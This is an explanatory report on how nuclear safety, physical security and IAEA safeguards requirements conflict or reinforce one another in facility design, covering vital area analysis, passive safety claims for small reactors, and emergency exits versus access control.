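# Design conflicts and synergies among nuclear safety, security and safeguards

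## What safety, security and safeguards each demand of a facility

A nuclear facility, whether a power reactor, an enrichment plant or a spent fuel store, must meet three separate sets of requirements. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and limiting their harm to workers, the public and the environment. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts by people or groups other than the state. Safeguards are the measures an inspectorate, chiefly the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), uses to verify that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons or misusing its facilities. Specialists call the three together 3S and any two of them 2S.

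Safety, security and safeguards requirements apply to the same walls, doors, pipes and instruments. A concrete wall that contains radioactive gas also keeps out attackers, but it may block inspectors' access. A design decision that affects more than one discipline is called an interface. The interface is a conflict when a measure for one discipline hinders another, and a synergy when it helps another.

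### Accidents, malicious people and the state

Safety analysts deal with events that nobody intends. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), written by a group of the agency's safety advisers, lists the usual ones: earthquakes and floods, broken pipes, fires, loss of electric power, and staff who apply a procedure wrongly. Security specialists deal with saboteurs and thieves, who can choose the worst moment to act and study the protective measures to find a way around them. At most power plants the chief worry is sabotage that causes a large radioactive release. Theft matters more at facilities that store weapons-usable material, and at reactors that use fresh mixed oxide fuel, which contains plutonium.

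In safeguards, the possible adversary is the state itself, together with the operator that runs the facility under its authority. For most countries, the legal basis is an agreement with the IAEA under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The model text for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153), was negotiated by a committee that the IAEA's Board of Governors set up (VCDNP, 2022). The state accepts safeguards on all the relevant uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful activities so that the IAEA can verify that none of it goes into nuclear explosives.

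The narrower technical aim is to detect, in good time, the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. Matthew Bunn's *International Safeguards* gives this as 8 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking material from its own plant, but the risk of early detection is supposed to deter it from trying.

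### Who sets the requirements and who checks them

Safety regulation makes the operator responsible for showing that its facility is safe. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), by two IAEA advisory groups, describes the usual arrangement. The operator works out a design basis accident, a hypothetical accident that the plant must withstand, and demonstrates on conservative assumptions that it would cause no unacceptable radiological harm inside or outside the facility. A national regulator reviews that work, grants the licence and inspects the plant. The operator keeps prime responsibility because, according to the IAEA's safety advisers in 2010, its staff are best placed to identify the risks.

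For security, the state defines a design basis threat, which describes the number of attackers the facility must be protected against, their weapons and explosives, and their inside information. A company could not write this document alone because the government holds the intelligence about real threats. The document is usually secret. The operator must be able to defend the site against the attackers it describes, and the state takes over when an attack exceeds that level. The operator is still a defender, but any of its employees might help an attacker, so the state ensures that someone checks their trustworthiness.

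Under safeguards, the operator measures and records its nuclear material, the state reports those figures to the IAEA, and IAEA inspectors check whether the declarations are correct and complete. The requirements come from the state's agreement with the IAEA and from subsidiary arrangements that set the procedures. The IAEA has a legal right to inspect only for safeguards. For safety and security, it publishes standards and guidance that states can choose whether to adopt, and it sends review teams when a state asks for them.

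The levels of trust differ because an operator has strong reasons of its own to avoid a meltdown or a break-in, while its government might gain from diverting plutonium. A domestic regulator can correct for any temptation the operator has to economize on precautions. But a government that had decided to divert plutonium could order the operator to cooperate and falsify the plant's records, and the domestic regulator could not vouch for those records because it belongs to the same state. This also makes it harder than it sounds to arrange joint-use equipment, meaning instruments whose data serve both the operator and the inspectorate.

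Countries divide domestic regulation differently. According to the IAEA's advisers, Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States each have one regulator for safety, security and safeguards. Australia and France have one regulator for safety and another for security and the control of nuclear material. Having a single regulator makes coordination easier, but it still depends on police and intelligence services for much of what it knows about attackers.

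### The basic tools

A reactor designer has to preserve three functions in every condition of the plant: control of the chain reaction, removal of heat from the reactor and the fuel store, and confinement of radioactive material. The IAEA sets these out in its design standard for nuclear power plants, SSR-2/1, first issued in 2012. The main method is defence in depth, which the standard divides into five levels:

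1. Sound siting, design and construction prevent departures from normal operation.
2. Control systems and procedures catch the departures that happen anyway.
3. Safety systems stop an accident from damaging the reactor core or causing a significant release off the site.
4. If they fail, further measures confine the radioactive material and keep releases low.
5. Emergency centres and plans limit the harm from whatever escapes.

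A series of physical barriers supports these levels, typically the metal tube around the fuel, the steel of the cooling circuit and the containment building. The levels should be as independent of one another as practicable, so that the failure of one does not cause the next to fail.

Security also works in layers, but its designers judge them by time. Sensors and guards detect an intruder, barriers add delay, and a response force stops the attack. Delay is useful only after detection. Suppose that armed police need fifteen minutes to reach a site and that an attacker needs twenty to break through every wall and door. The police will arrive in time if an alarm sounds at the outer fence, but not if the first alarm comes when only five minutes of cutting remain. The layers surround the vital areas, where sabotage of equipment or material could cause a serious radioactive release.

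Safeguards inspectors rely first on material accounting, which resembles bookkeeping with a periodic stock-take. The operator divides the plant into material balance areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and at intervals measures what is there. In its simplest form the test is a subtraction:

*material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory*

Where fuel comes as countable items, such as the assemblies of an ordinary water-cooled reactor, the count should be exact. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, every term in the material balance carries a measurement error, so the balance is seldom exactly zero even when nobody has taken anything. A one percent error on 800 kilograms of plutonium is 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity.

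Containment and surveillance cover the time between inspections. Safeguards inspectors measure the contents of a cask once, seal it and point a camera at it. On the next visit they check the seal and the recording. An unbroken record gives them continuity of knowledge, so they need not measure the contents again. If the camera loses power or someone breaks the seal, the record lapses and they may have to repeat the measurement. The IAEA's safety advisers pointed out that seals and surveillance systems may help to detect a theft but do not necessarily prevent one, which is the purpose of security measures such as locks.

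Inspectors also check that each facility was built according to the design information the state gave the IAEA, because an undeclared pipe or passage could be used to divert nuclear material.

### Why safety came first in design

Safety is the oldest of the three, which explains part of its lead over security but very little of its lead over safeguards. The IAEA's Statute, approved in 1956, already authorized the agency both to develop safety standards and to apply safeguards.

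Guidance on security came later. According to the IAEA's advisory groups, the first international recommendations on physical protection appeared in March 1972, and the 1975 update dealt only with the theft of nuclear material and its recovery. The fifth revision, from 2011, also covered sabotage. The agency began its Nuclear Security Series only in 2006, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the subject a higher priority. Much of the world's reactor fleet was already running by then, so owners had to add many of the new protective measures to existing buildings.

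Security is also harder to design for in advance. *The Meaning of Risk for Safety, Security, and Safeguards* (Kovacic, Parada and colleagues) compares how engineers handle risk in each field. In safety, they can express risk as a set of triplets (scenario, probability and consequence), and decades of reactor operation help them estimate the values. In security, they can estimate how likely an attack is to succeed once it begins and how much damage it would do, but they cannot confidently estimate how likely anyone is to attempt one. Attackers also change their methods. The design basis threat is generally classified and differs from state to state, so a vendor hoping to sell one reactor in several countries has no single attacker to design against.

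Safeguards are considered last, mostly for institutional reasons. The inspectorate, not the vendor, devises a facility's safeguards approach, and according to Kovacic and colleagues it usually receives the design information when the design is already final. Designers tend to see safeguards as something for the IAEA, the state and the operator to negotiate later. They answer to shareholders and see no clear financial return from starting sooner. Kovacic and colleagues also complain of "little or no design guidance" on safeguards, even though they cite a series of IAEA guides for particular facility types. Presumably they mean that designers need something closer to a specification.

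This late start did limited damage with ordinary water-cooled reactors because the IAEA knows the technology well. It is riskier with newer designs. Some use fuel in liquid or bulk form that nobody can count item by item, and suitable instruments may not exist when the design is ready. Any rebuilding at that stage takes the operator time and money, and Kovacic and colleagues argue that the vendor then suffers too, because its reactor becomes harder to sell. The IAEA's *Security during the Lifetime of a Nuclear Facility* similarly advises considering security early in the design, when it can still fit with safety, safeguards and operations.

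### What Requirement 8 asks

Under Requirement 8 of the IAEA's design standard, SSR-2/1, those responsible for a nuclear power plant must integrate the design and implementation of safety measures, nuclear security measures, and the arrangements for the state's system of accounting for and controlling nuclear material "so that they do not compromise one another".

That is a minimum, since it forbids mutual damage but does not require anyone to look for synergies. It also gives no method for finding conflicts and no order of priority when two measures are incompatible. Requirement 7, on defence in depth, has five numbered paragraphs of detail, while Requirement 8 has none. Elsewhere, the standard excludes security and material accounting from its scope. Although the heading of Requirement 8 includes the word "safeguards", its text covers only the state's own accounting system and does not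 mention room for IAEA cameras or inspectors' access to the fuel. Like other IAEA safety standards, the standard has force in a country only as far as national law or the regulator adopts it.

The current edition dates from 2016. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2026) outlines a full revision, targeted for publication in the second quarter of 2031. To reduce later backfitting, IAEA staff intend to consider from the early stages of design how safety interacts with security and with safeguards, and they may include an appendix explaining these interfaces. The revision would also extend the standard beyond land-based water-cooled plants, drawing partly on the work of a forum of national regulators that has published joint positions on small modular reactors (factory-built units of up to about 300 megawatts of electricity).

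### Two kinds of access

If the standard does not tell designers where to look for conflicts, it would help to know what causes them. In *Interfaces among Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S)*, Sanders, Pope and colleagues (2015), of Argonne National Laboratory and the US Department of Energy, observed that most earlier work had treated the disciplines in pairs, with safeguards and safety the least studied pair. They traced the conflicts and synergies to the need people in these fields have for access to nuclear material and to information about it.

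Safety and security both restrict access to nuclear material, since fewer people near it means fewer radiation doses and fewer opportunities for theft. Safeguards, however, require access so that inspectors can see, measure and seal the material. The inspection measurements, seals and cameras can still yield data useful to safety and security staff.

Safety, security and safeguards all require knowing what material is present and where, so shared records could save work for all three. But some of that information would help a thief or saboteur, so security staff want to limit it to a few people. Safety engineers, by contrast, are used to publishing what went wrong at one plant so that others can avoid the same accident.

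Sanders and colleagues reviewed the provisions of the model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, and the model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places. They marked each provision's interaction with security and with safety as C for a potential conflict, S for a potential synergy, C/S for both, or "not applicable". Article 83, on advance notice of inspections, is marked S for both security and safety, while Article 84, on unannounced inspections, is marked C for both. They do not explain these marks, but the reasons are easy to infer. Advance notice lets the operator arrange escorts and radiation protection. An unannounced inspection requires guards to admit a visitor at short notice to an area they are supposed to keep people out of, and giving more notice would defeat the purpose of the inspection.

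The provisions on accounting records, such as Article 56, get a C for security and an S for safety. A detailed list of what is stored where would be as useful to a thief as it is to a radiation protection officer.

Other marks are less useful to a designer. Articles 70 to 81, which cover the types, scope, access and frequency of inspections, are all marked C/S in both columns. This is probably correct, but it doesn't distinguish any article from the others. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol is marked C in both columns, the same mark given to provisions that create conflicts, although it was written to settle one. It covers managed access, which lets inspectors do their work while the facility protects sensitive information and follows its safety rules.

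Sanders and colleagues concede that marking at this level is subjective. They write that the result depends on the type of facility, its design and operation, and its safety and security requirements, and that conflicts and synergies become clearer as the requirements become more specific. They do not report having a second team repeat the exercise to see whether it reached the same marks. The tables are best read as a list of places to look, drawn up by four experienced people. The distinction between the two kinds of access is more reliable because it is based on each discipline's purpose.

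Because every row begins with a safeguards provision, the table also omits conflicts between safety and security alone. For example, a barrier that delays an attacker can also slow workers trying to leave in an emergency. This conflict does not involve safeguards, since the workers need only a way out of the building and not the nuclear material or information about it. The IAEA's safety advisers gave this as their first example of a conflict. They had left out safeguards in 2010, on the ground that at power plants safeguards do not typically interact with safety in similar ways.

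## Design features that serve more than one purpose

Heavy barriers provide the clearest synergy among safety, security and safeguards, although they can slow workers who need to escape. In the IAEA's *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023), a working group of national regulators describes how one reactor building serves all three. Its walls contain a release, keep attackers out and give substantial protection against impacts such as an aircraft crash. For safeguards, they help ensure that nobody removes nuclear material undetected.

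The regulators don't explain the safeguards benefit further, but it probably comes from the small number of exits. Spent fuel travels in a heavy shielded cask, which can leave a thick-walled building only through an opening large enough for it. Inspectors can watch those few openings instead of every wall. This works only if the building matches the drawings the state gave the IAEA.

In a footnote, the working group objects to the word "synergy" but keeps it because it is widely used. A thick wall may improve both safety and security, but the combined effect is no greater than the sum of the two separate benefits. The owner saves money by building one wall instead of two.

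A wall built for safety may also be strong enough for security, but not always. Safety engineers already design high-consequence plants to withstand earthquakes, extreme winds, explosions and aircraft impacts. The IAEA's current guide on the subject, *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024), advises analysts to compare these loads with the load from an attack launched outside the fence. If one of the design loads is at least as severe, analysts may drop that attack from further study. Otherwise they have to calculate whether the structure would hold.

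Some hazards lead designers to build strong walls inside the plant as well. Cipiti (2024), in *Advanced Reactor Safeguards and Security*, gives the example of liquid sodium, a reactor coolant that burns in air. Designers typically enclose the sodium in hardened walls for safety, and the same walls delay a saboteur.

### Cooling equipment, records and molten fuel

A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because the radioactive material in its fuel is still decaying. The plant has to pass this decay heat to the air or water outside, so designers cannot seal the cooling equipment in concrete. Cipiti, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recommends putting the vents on the roof, where intruders cannot easily reach them, and adding enclosures or other barriers. The roof location interferes little with cooling, since hot air rises.

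A rooftop location gives less protection against attacks from a distance. The IAEA guide treats attacks launched from outside the site as a separate type, and its examples include drones, missiles and the destruction of a heat sink (the air or water that receives the heat). A person on foot cannot reach rooftop vents, but a drone could presumably hit them more easily than equipment in a basement. An enclosure would help against both kinds of attack, provided air can still flow through it.

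The IAEA working group notes that one nuclear material accounting system can serve both security and safeguards. For security, it should address both abrupt theft, in which someone takes the material in a single event, and protracted theft, in which someone takes small amounts over many occasions. An employee who carries out a little material each month might get past the guards every time, but the missing amounts add up in the material balance. A state that diverted material slowly would leave the same kind of shortfall, unless it also falsified the records.

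Safeguards inspectors and security staff may need different levels of detail from a shared system. In *Lessons Learned from Exploring Safety, Security, and Safeguards Interfaces*, Williams, Cipiti and colleagues give the example of a reactor fueled by many small graphite balls, called pebbles. They suppose that a storage canister of 2,000 spent pebbles contains one significant quantity of nuclear material. Inspectors could then count canisters, since one lost pebble would hardly matter to them. It would matter to security staff, because a terrorist could use it to spread radioactive contamination. A shared system therefore has to include controls on single pebbles, even though inspectors don't need them.

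Keeping melted fuel inside the steel reactor vessel during a severe accident can benefit both safety and safeguards. Engineers can try to do this by cooling the vessel from outside, for example. The working group recommends that designers of small modular reactors aim for this where it applies. It is more likely to succeed in a small water-cooled reactor, which produces less decay heat and has more surface area for its volume.

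Keeping molten fuel inside the reactor vessel improves safety because the fuel does not attack the concrete below or spread through the containment building. The regulators state that this also benefits safeguards but do not explain why. The reason is probably that the nuclear material stays in one known place. Inspectors could no longer count fuel assemblies, but they could still watch the vessel to confirm that nobody had removed anything.

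### How safety analysis identifies vital areas

Designers cannot put every pump and cable behind hardened walls, so they need to know which ones matter most. Safety engineers have already done much of this work in probabilistic safety assessments, which estimate how often accidents would damage the reactor core. An event tree traces what could happen after an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, depending on which safety systems work. A fault tree traces the failure of one system back to the broken parts that could cause it.

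The IAEA guide shows how to turn this information into a list of places to protect:

1. Analysts assume that sabotage succeeds and ask whether the radioactive material on the site could cause a release above the state's threshold. If it could not, they can stop there.
2. They list the events that an attacker could cause, starting with those in the safety analysis.
3. They build a logic model of the events, alone or in combination, that would lead to a serious release.
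4. They inspect the plant and replace each event in the model with the room or rooms from which someone could cause it.
5. They work out which sets of rooms, if protected, would block every combination.
6. They choose one set, weighing its cost and effectiveness against its effects on safety, operations and emergency response.

A hypothetical plant has two diesel generators, in rooms A and B, which both supply the cooling pumps through electrical switchgear in room C. Under the guide, analysts assume that grid power is already lost, because attackers can cut a power line far from the site and the plant's guards cannot prevent it. The attackers could then stop the pumps by destroying both generators or the switchgear alone, so the dangerous combinations of rooms are "A and B" and "C".

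The operator has to protect room C. To block the other combination, it needs to protect only one of the generator rooms, so it can choose A and C or B and C, whichever causes less trouble for maintenance crews. Varnado and Whitehead, also of Sandia, describe a procedure of this kind for US power plants, whose owners must place vital equipment in vital areas. The procedure is meant to find the minimum set of areas that must be designated to prevent every sabotage scenario.

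The IAEA guide warns that designating too many vital areas out of caution could harm safety, operations and emergency response, and raise costs. Early in a design, engineers can move unimportant equipment out of these areas so that fewer people need to enter them.

However, protecting only a minimum set of equipment can leave the plant with little margin. If attackers destroyed the unprotected generator in room B, cooling would depend on the one in room A, which might fail to start or be under maintenance. Analysts following the guide therefore consider equipment that is out of service and examine the plant in its different operating states.

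### Calculating the danger once an attack happens

For an ordinary accident, safety analysts multiply two numbers and then add up the results for all the initiating events they have identified:

*core damage frequency = frequency of the initiating event × probability that the event leads to core damage*

Analysts cannot calculate the overall probability of core damage from sabotage because nobody can estimate the probability of an attack with confidence. The IAEA working group explains that they instead set the probability of the attack to one and use the safety model to calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage if the attack takes place.

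Suppose that a reactor has two separate sets of cooling equipment, called trains, and that either one is enough to cool the core. Each train fails at random once in every 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both trains fail together with probability

*1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000*

An attacker now cuts the grid connection, which creates a demand for cooling, and destroys everything in one room. If both trains are in that room, core damage is certain in this simple model. If they are in separate rooms, the chance of core damage is 1 in 100, because the surviving train could still fail.

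| Layout | Both trains fail at random | Core damage after an attack on one room | Core damage after an attack on both rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains in one room | 1 in 10,000 | Certain | Not applicable |
| Trains in separate rooms | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Certain |

Both layouts have the same random failure figure, so that figure alone gives a designer no reason to pay for a second room. After an attack on one room, however, the separate layout is a hundred times better. The IAEA guide recommends putting redundant safety equipment in different vital areas for this reason. Separation also helps safety, because a fire or flood in a shared room could disable both trains, and their failures would then not be independent.

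An attacker who reaches both rooms removes this advantage. The value of the second room therefore depends on how long the attacker needs to reach it and whether guards can arrive first, but the calculation includes neither factor.

According to the working group, analysts can also use the method to rank attack scenarios and decide which protective measures to strengthen. Such a ranking can mislead, because setting every attack's probability to one treats an armed assault as being as likely as a simple act by an employee with a key. Safety analysts also add up the risks of many possible accidents, whereas an attacker chooses one target, so the worst scenario within the attacker's ability may matter more than the total.

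The safety model was built for accidents, and some of its omissions make sabotage look less dangerous than it is. Williams and colleagues point out that safety analysts screen out very unlikely initiating events, some of which an attacker could cause on purpose. One example is an explosion that destroys every cooling train at once. The IAEA guide tells security analysts to put such events back and to consider radioactive material outside the core, such as spent fuel, which a basic assessment of core damage leaves out.

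Another simplification may exaggerate the danger. *A Dynamic, Integrated Approach to Vital Area Identification*, by Cohn, Sandt and colleagues, notes that security analysts assume core damage is imminent as soon as attackers sabotage any vital area, and do not model what happens afterwards. For a reactor that would take many hours to overheat, this ignores the time in which police could retake the site and engineers could restore cooling.

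Even with these limits, designers can use the method to compare layouts before construction. *Security by facility design for sabotage protection* (2017) applied it to a station blackout, in which a plant loses its normal and emergency alternating-current power. The study considered how easily an attacker could reach vital equipment and how widely it was spread out, and showed that a design change could reduce the risk from sabotage.

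### Whether passive safety reduces the need for security

Many developers of small reactors rely on passive safety, meaning systems that keep the reactor safe without operators, control signals or electric power. For example, water may circulate because warm water rises, or flow into the reactor by gravity. The attackers in the example above stopped the cooling by destroying generators and switchgear. Destroying that equipment would not stop the cooling in a reactor that cools itself without electricity.

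Small reactors also contain less radioactive material and produce less decay heat. The IAEA working group reports a claim that small reactors have a core damage frequency 100 times lower than that of large reactors. Developers claim that passive safety will prevent a significant off-site release even after an attack.

They have a commercial reason to make this case. As Williams and colleagues explain, a smaller reactor earns less money to pay for guards, but the country's design basis threat probably stays the same. The owner still has to staff every guard post through nights, weekends and holidays.

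Regulators say that developers have to justify the claim in a security risk assessment. Renda, Cojazzi and colleagues address it more directly in *Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S) Interface Identification and Characterisation*, written for the Generation IV International Forum, through which 13 countries and Euratom coordinate research on new reactor types. They accept that the pebble-bed reactor in their case study could be "walk-away safe", meaning it would stay safe if its operators left, but add that this does not imply walk-away security and that passive safety is not the same as passive security.

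Williams and colleagues make the same point, as do Cipiti and Evans in *3S-Informed Security for Next Generation Nuclear Facilities*. Cipiti is an author of all three papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but the argument is sound. Engineers design a passive system to work after the accidents they have foreseen, but an attacker could block its air duct, drain its water tank or break open a pipe that would practically never burst by itself.

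Security analysts who use a probabilistic safety assessment to find vital areas may also overlook the passive equipment on which the reactor's safety depends. According to Williams and colleagues, such an assessment would leave out passive systems because they have no moving parts that can fail.

The claimed hundredfold improvement also applies only to accidents. Suppose the designer in the invented example makes each cooling train ten times more reliable, so it fails once in 1,000 demands. Random failures now disable both trains together once in a million demands, 100 times less often than before. If the trains share a room, an attack on that room still makes core damage certain. If they are in separate rooms, the chance of core damage after an attack on one room falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Better reliability therefore helps against sabotage only where some equipment survives the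 attack, and then by a factor of ten.

There is a stronger case that passive systems give outside responders more time. Williams and colleagues write that getting an outside force to a small reactor within an hour is challenging, while eight hours is much more realistic. If the core can go that long without its damaged cooling system, a distant police force could arrive in time to help. Renda and colleagues agree that longer accident timelines may allow outside help, though only in some scenarios.

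Slow heating of the fuel gives defenders extra time against only some types of sabotage. The IAEA guide distinguishes indirect sabotage, in which the energy of the nuclear material itself causes the release, from direct sabotage, in which the attacker supplies the energy. Disabling the cooling so that the fuel overheats is indirect, and the fuel may take hours or days to reach that point. Blowing up a container of radioactive material is direct and does not depend on heating the fuel, so the defenders still need to stop the attacker at the barriers.

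An eight-hour margin has to cover travel to the site, the fight with the attackers and any repairs. The guide says that analysts should not count mobile pumps, generators or repair work until they are confirmed to be in place and working, and should consider whether attackers might still be on the site.

Cipiti and Evans describe the analysis a developer would need to claim credit for enhanced safety. The developer would identify the possible sabotage targets, calculate how the accident would develop over time after the loss of each one, and compare this with the timing of the attackers' route through the plant. The aim is to show that responders could stop the attack before the radiation dose outside the site exceeded a set limit. When they wrote, this approach was new and the modelling tools still needed research.

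Cipiti and Evans also report on designs that rely on outside responders arriving after 30 or 60 minutes. The designers added hardened doors, fog and slippery surfaces to slow attackers, and the protection was highly effective in modelling. Cipiti and Evans question whether responders could arrive that quickly and whether the extra barriers would be worth their cost, especially for the smallest reactors.

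A developer might do better to argue from the amount of radioactive material than from passive cooling. In the first step of the IAEA guide's method, analysts ignore all protection and ask what sabotage could release. If the worst result is below the state's threshold, no further sabotage analysis is needed, and this conclusion does not depend on any cooling system surviving. The material would still need protection against theft. A site with several reactors contains more material, so a result for one unit may not hold for the whole site.

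### Compact and below-ground layouts

Small reactors are often compact, which helps both safety and security. The IAEA working group notes that a compact plant resists earthquakes better and is a smaller target for a missile. It may also be easier for guards to defend. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping the reactor and spent fuel together, so that fewer areas need strong protection and entrances can be limited.

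But a compact plant may have fewer barriers between the outside and its vital areas, and attackers who get through one door may reach several targets. The working group warns that if all the targets and safety equipment are in one small area, attackers could destroy them at the same time. Cipiti and Evans add that older large reactors had considerable distance between vital areas, whereas small reactors' systems overlap much more.

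A designer can keep targets together and still separate safety equipment by putting the reactor and spent fuel in one protected building and placing the two cooling trains in separate rooms within it. The reactor and the spent fuel both need strong protection wherever they are, because sabotage of either could be serious. Putting them behind the same barriers requires fewer guards and doors, although an attacker who gets through can then reach both. The cooling trains are separated because each is a backup for the other, and a single explosion could destroy both if they were together.

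Separate rooms take up space, and a compact plant has little of it. The working group advises designers to reserve enough space early for safety, security and safeguards equipment.

Similarly, building below ground reduces the danger from an aircraft crash but may increase the danger from flooding, which an attacker could cause deliberately. The IAEA guide describes a case in which someone sabotages the drains and then blows open a cooling water pipe, flooding equipment near or below the break. Safety analysts might have found the drains adequate, since they had no reason to assume that the drains and the pipe would fail together.

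Cipiti lists the choice between underground and above-ground siting as a tension between security and safety, but the only effect he mentions is a benefit. Placing a small reactor below ground can reduce radiation exposure for armed responders stationed inside the building. This also affects their daily working conditions, since Renda and colleagues note that guards posted in a radiological area face limits on food and drink.

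## Emergency exits and access control

Everyone who works behind a nuclear plant's barriers, including the guards, must be able to leave quickly in a fire or a radiation accident. Safety engineers therefore want several exits spread around the building, so that one fire cannot block them all. They keep the routes short and fit doors that open from the inside without a key or card.

Security designers want as few openings as possible, because each one is a possible way in and needs its own lock, sensor and barrier. The IAEA's *Management of the Interface between Nuclear Safety and Security for Research Reactors* (2016) notes that exits that let people out fast create a vulnerability attackers could exploit, but that limiting the exits puts staff at greater risk.

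Safety engineers and security designers both compare two times. The engineers ask whether people can get out before smoke, steam or radiation makes the route unusable, and the designers ask whether guards can arrive before an intruder reaches the target.

### The timing rule

The security comparison has to hold on every path into the building, because the attacker chooses which one to use:

*delay remaining after detection, on the weakest path > response time*

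Response time starts when a sensor detects an intruder. It includes the time to judge whether the alarm is real and the time guards need to travel and take up positions. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), lists "balanced delay" among the principles of a protection system. This means making each layer about equally strong all the way round, since an attacker will avoid the strongest part.

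An emergency exit can help workers escape but make it easier for an intruder to get in. In a hypothetical plant, guards need 300 seconds after an alarm to reach a pump room, and the main route delays an intruder for 420 seconds, so the guards arrive 120 seconds early. Safety reviewers then find that workers would need 200 seconds to leave by the main route, but smoke could block it after 150 seconds. The owner adds an emergency exit that lets workers leave in 60 seconds.

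The exit also gives an intruder a path that takes only 90 seconds. Guards would now arrive 210 seconds too late, and the strong doors on the main route no longer help because the intruder can bypass them. Removing the exit would put the workers back in danger, so the designer fits it with a barrier that takes 240 seconds to get through from the outside but opens freely from the inside. The path now takes 330 seconds, and the guards arrive with 30 seconds to spare.

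| Path | Delay after the alarm | Margin over a 300-second response |
|---|---|---|
| Main route | 420 seconds | +120 seconds |
| New exit without the barrier | 90 seconds | −210 seconds |
| New exit, alarm sounds before the barrier | 330 seconds | +30 seconds |
| New exit, alarm sounds only after the barrier | 90 seconds | −210 seconds |

In the last row, the alarm sounds only when the door opens, so the barrier's 240 seconds of delay come before detection and do not count. Designers therefore try to detect people far from the target and put most of the delay close to it.

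A margin of 30 seconds is also thin, because response times vary. Suppose that the sensor detects nine intruders in ten and that guards arrive within 330 seconds in three exercises out of four. If the two are independent, the chance of interrupting an attack through the exit is

*0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675*

or about two in three. The owner could raise it with a stronger barrier at the exit, a better sensor or a guard post closer to the room. More delay on the main route would make no difference. And the calculation ends when the guards arrive, so it leaves out whether they would win the fight.

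### Doors that open freely only from the inside

The simplest one-way door has a push bar on the inside and no handle on the outside. It has to be heavy enough to delay an intruder but light enough for a frightened or injured person to open. It doesn't stop an employee from opening it for an accomplice, so guards need to know whenever it opens.

US rules require exits to be monitored but still let people leave quickly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quotes these rules in *Impact of Locked Doors and Barriers on Plant and Personnel Safety*, its review of locked doors at power plants. Every emergency exit in the protected area, the guarded zone around the plant, must have an alarm and a lock that allows prompt egress. Exits from vital areas must have intrusion detection equipment and locks that allow rapid egress.

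An NRC list of security features calls for alarms that indicate their type and location, so that guards can tell an opened emergency exit from an intrusion elsewhere. In a real evacuation, many exit alarms would sound within a minute or two. Guards would then need cameras to notice someone entering while others left.

The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would make these rules more flexible by relying more on performance-based criteria and allowing alternatives suited to different reactor designs. A designer might then find it easier to justify an unusual exit by its timing.

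The direction a door opens can create a conflict between fire safety and security. Fire standards commonly require doors on busy escape routes to open outward, because a crowd pressing against an inward-opening door can hold it shut. The IAEA describes a research reactor whose original doors served as both fire and security barriers. Fire standards later changed, and the doors no longer met the requirements for fire rating or opening direction. The facility could have upgraded the fire rating, but reversing the doors would have violated its security requirements. Safety and security staff proposed adding a second set of doors as fire doors. This solution takes up space and requires people to open two doors to leave.

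Many secure buildings use a mantrap, a small chamber with two doors that cannot both be open at once. It stops an intruder from following an employee inside, but it is slow. If a mantrap lets one person through every 10 seconds, 30 people need five minutes to leave, compared with half a minute through an open door at one person per second. A mantrap on an escape route therefore needs an emergency release that frees both doors for people going out.

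Once both doors open freely, nothing separates the room from the outside. A fenced cage around the exit can restore a barrier. Workers leave the building at once and wait inside the fence until a guard lets them go further. The IAEA's research reactor report describes the general principle as successive barriers that allow a staged evacuation, with at least one barrier always in place. The cage has to be large enough for everyone and far enough from the building that smoke or radioactive gas does not reach it. It also needs a way out that works if no guard arrives.

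Some workers may be safer staying inside in a safe haven, a protected room where people wait for rescue. This is useful during an armed attack, when running outside could take workers into gunfire, or during a release of radioactive gas elsewhere on the site. The room needs a strong door, its own clean air and a way to call for help. A fire in the same building could still trap people there, so a safe haven would seldom justify removing an exit.

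### Locks when the power fails

Many access doors have electric locks, and designers must decide what each lock does when it loses power. A fail-safe lock opens so that nobody is trapped, while a fail-secure lock stays shut so that nobody gets in. According to the IAEA, this question has come up at many research reactors during security upgrades. Its report distinguishes five ways a door can behave, by their effect on people on each side.

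| What the door does without power | People leaving | People entering | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks completely | Blocked | Blocked | Can trap workers |
| Locks from the outside only | Free | Blocked | Slows rescuers |
| Locks, but a key opens it under guard supervision | Need the key | Need the key | Depends on a guard or key being nearby |
| Unlocks but stays closed | Free | Free | Gives almost no delay |
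| Unlocks and swings open | Free | Free | Gives no delay at all |

An escape door that is locked only from the outside seems like the best compromise, but it can keep rescuers out. A key override solves this, but the key must be kept both secure and quickly available.

A power cut may come from a broken component, a serious accident or an attacker trying to make the doors lock or unlock. Unlocked doors could let the attacker in, while locked doors could help an attacker already inside hold the building against the police. The IAEA report therefore recommends that safety and security experts assess each door separately instead of applying a standard answer. Some facilities keep guards inside at all times to operate the locks by key, which preserves every function but increases wage costs.

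*Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), by a task force of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), recommends designing security equipment to fail in a secure manner only where this does not affect nuclear safety. It gives a mechanical backup for electric door controls as an example of good design. Giving safety priority in this way is more useful to a designer than a general call for balance, although the recommendation does not specify how small an effect on safety would count.

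### When an evacuation hides a theft

A barrier that opens freely outward does not slow a thief who is already inside. An employee could take material during a real emergency, or set off a false alarm and leave with the crowd. The IAEA recommends measures to make sure nobody has faked a safety event as a ruse or diversion.

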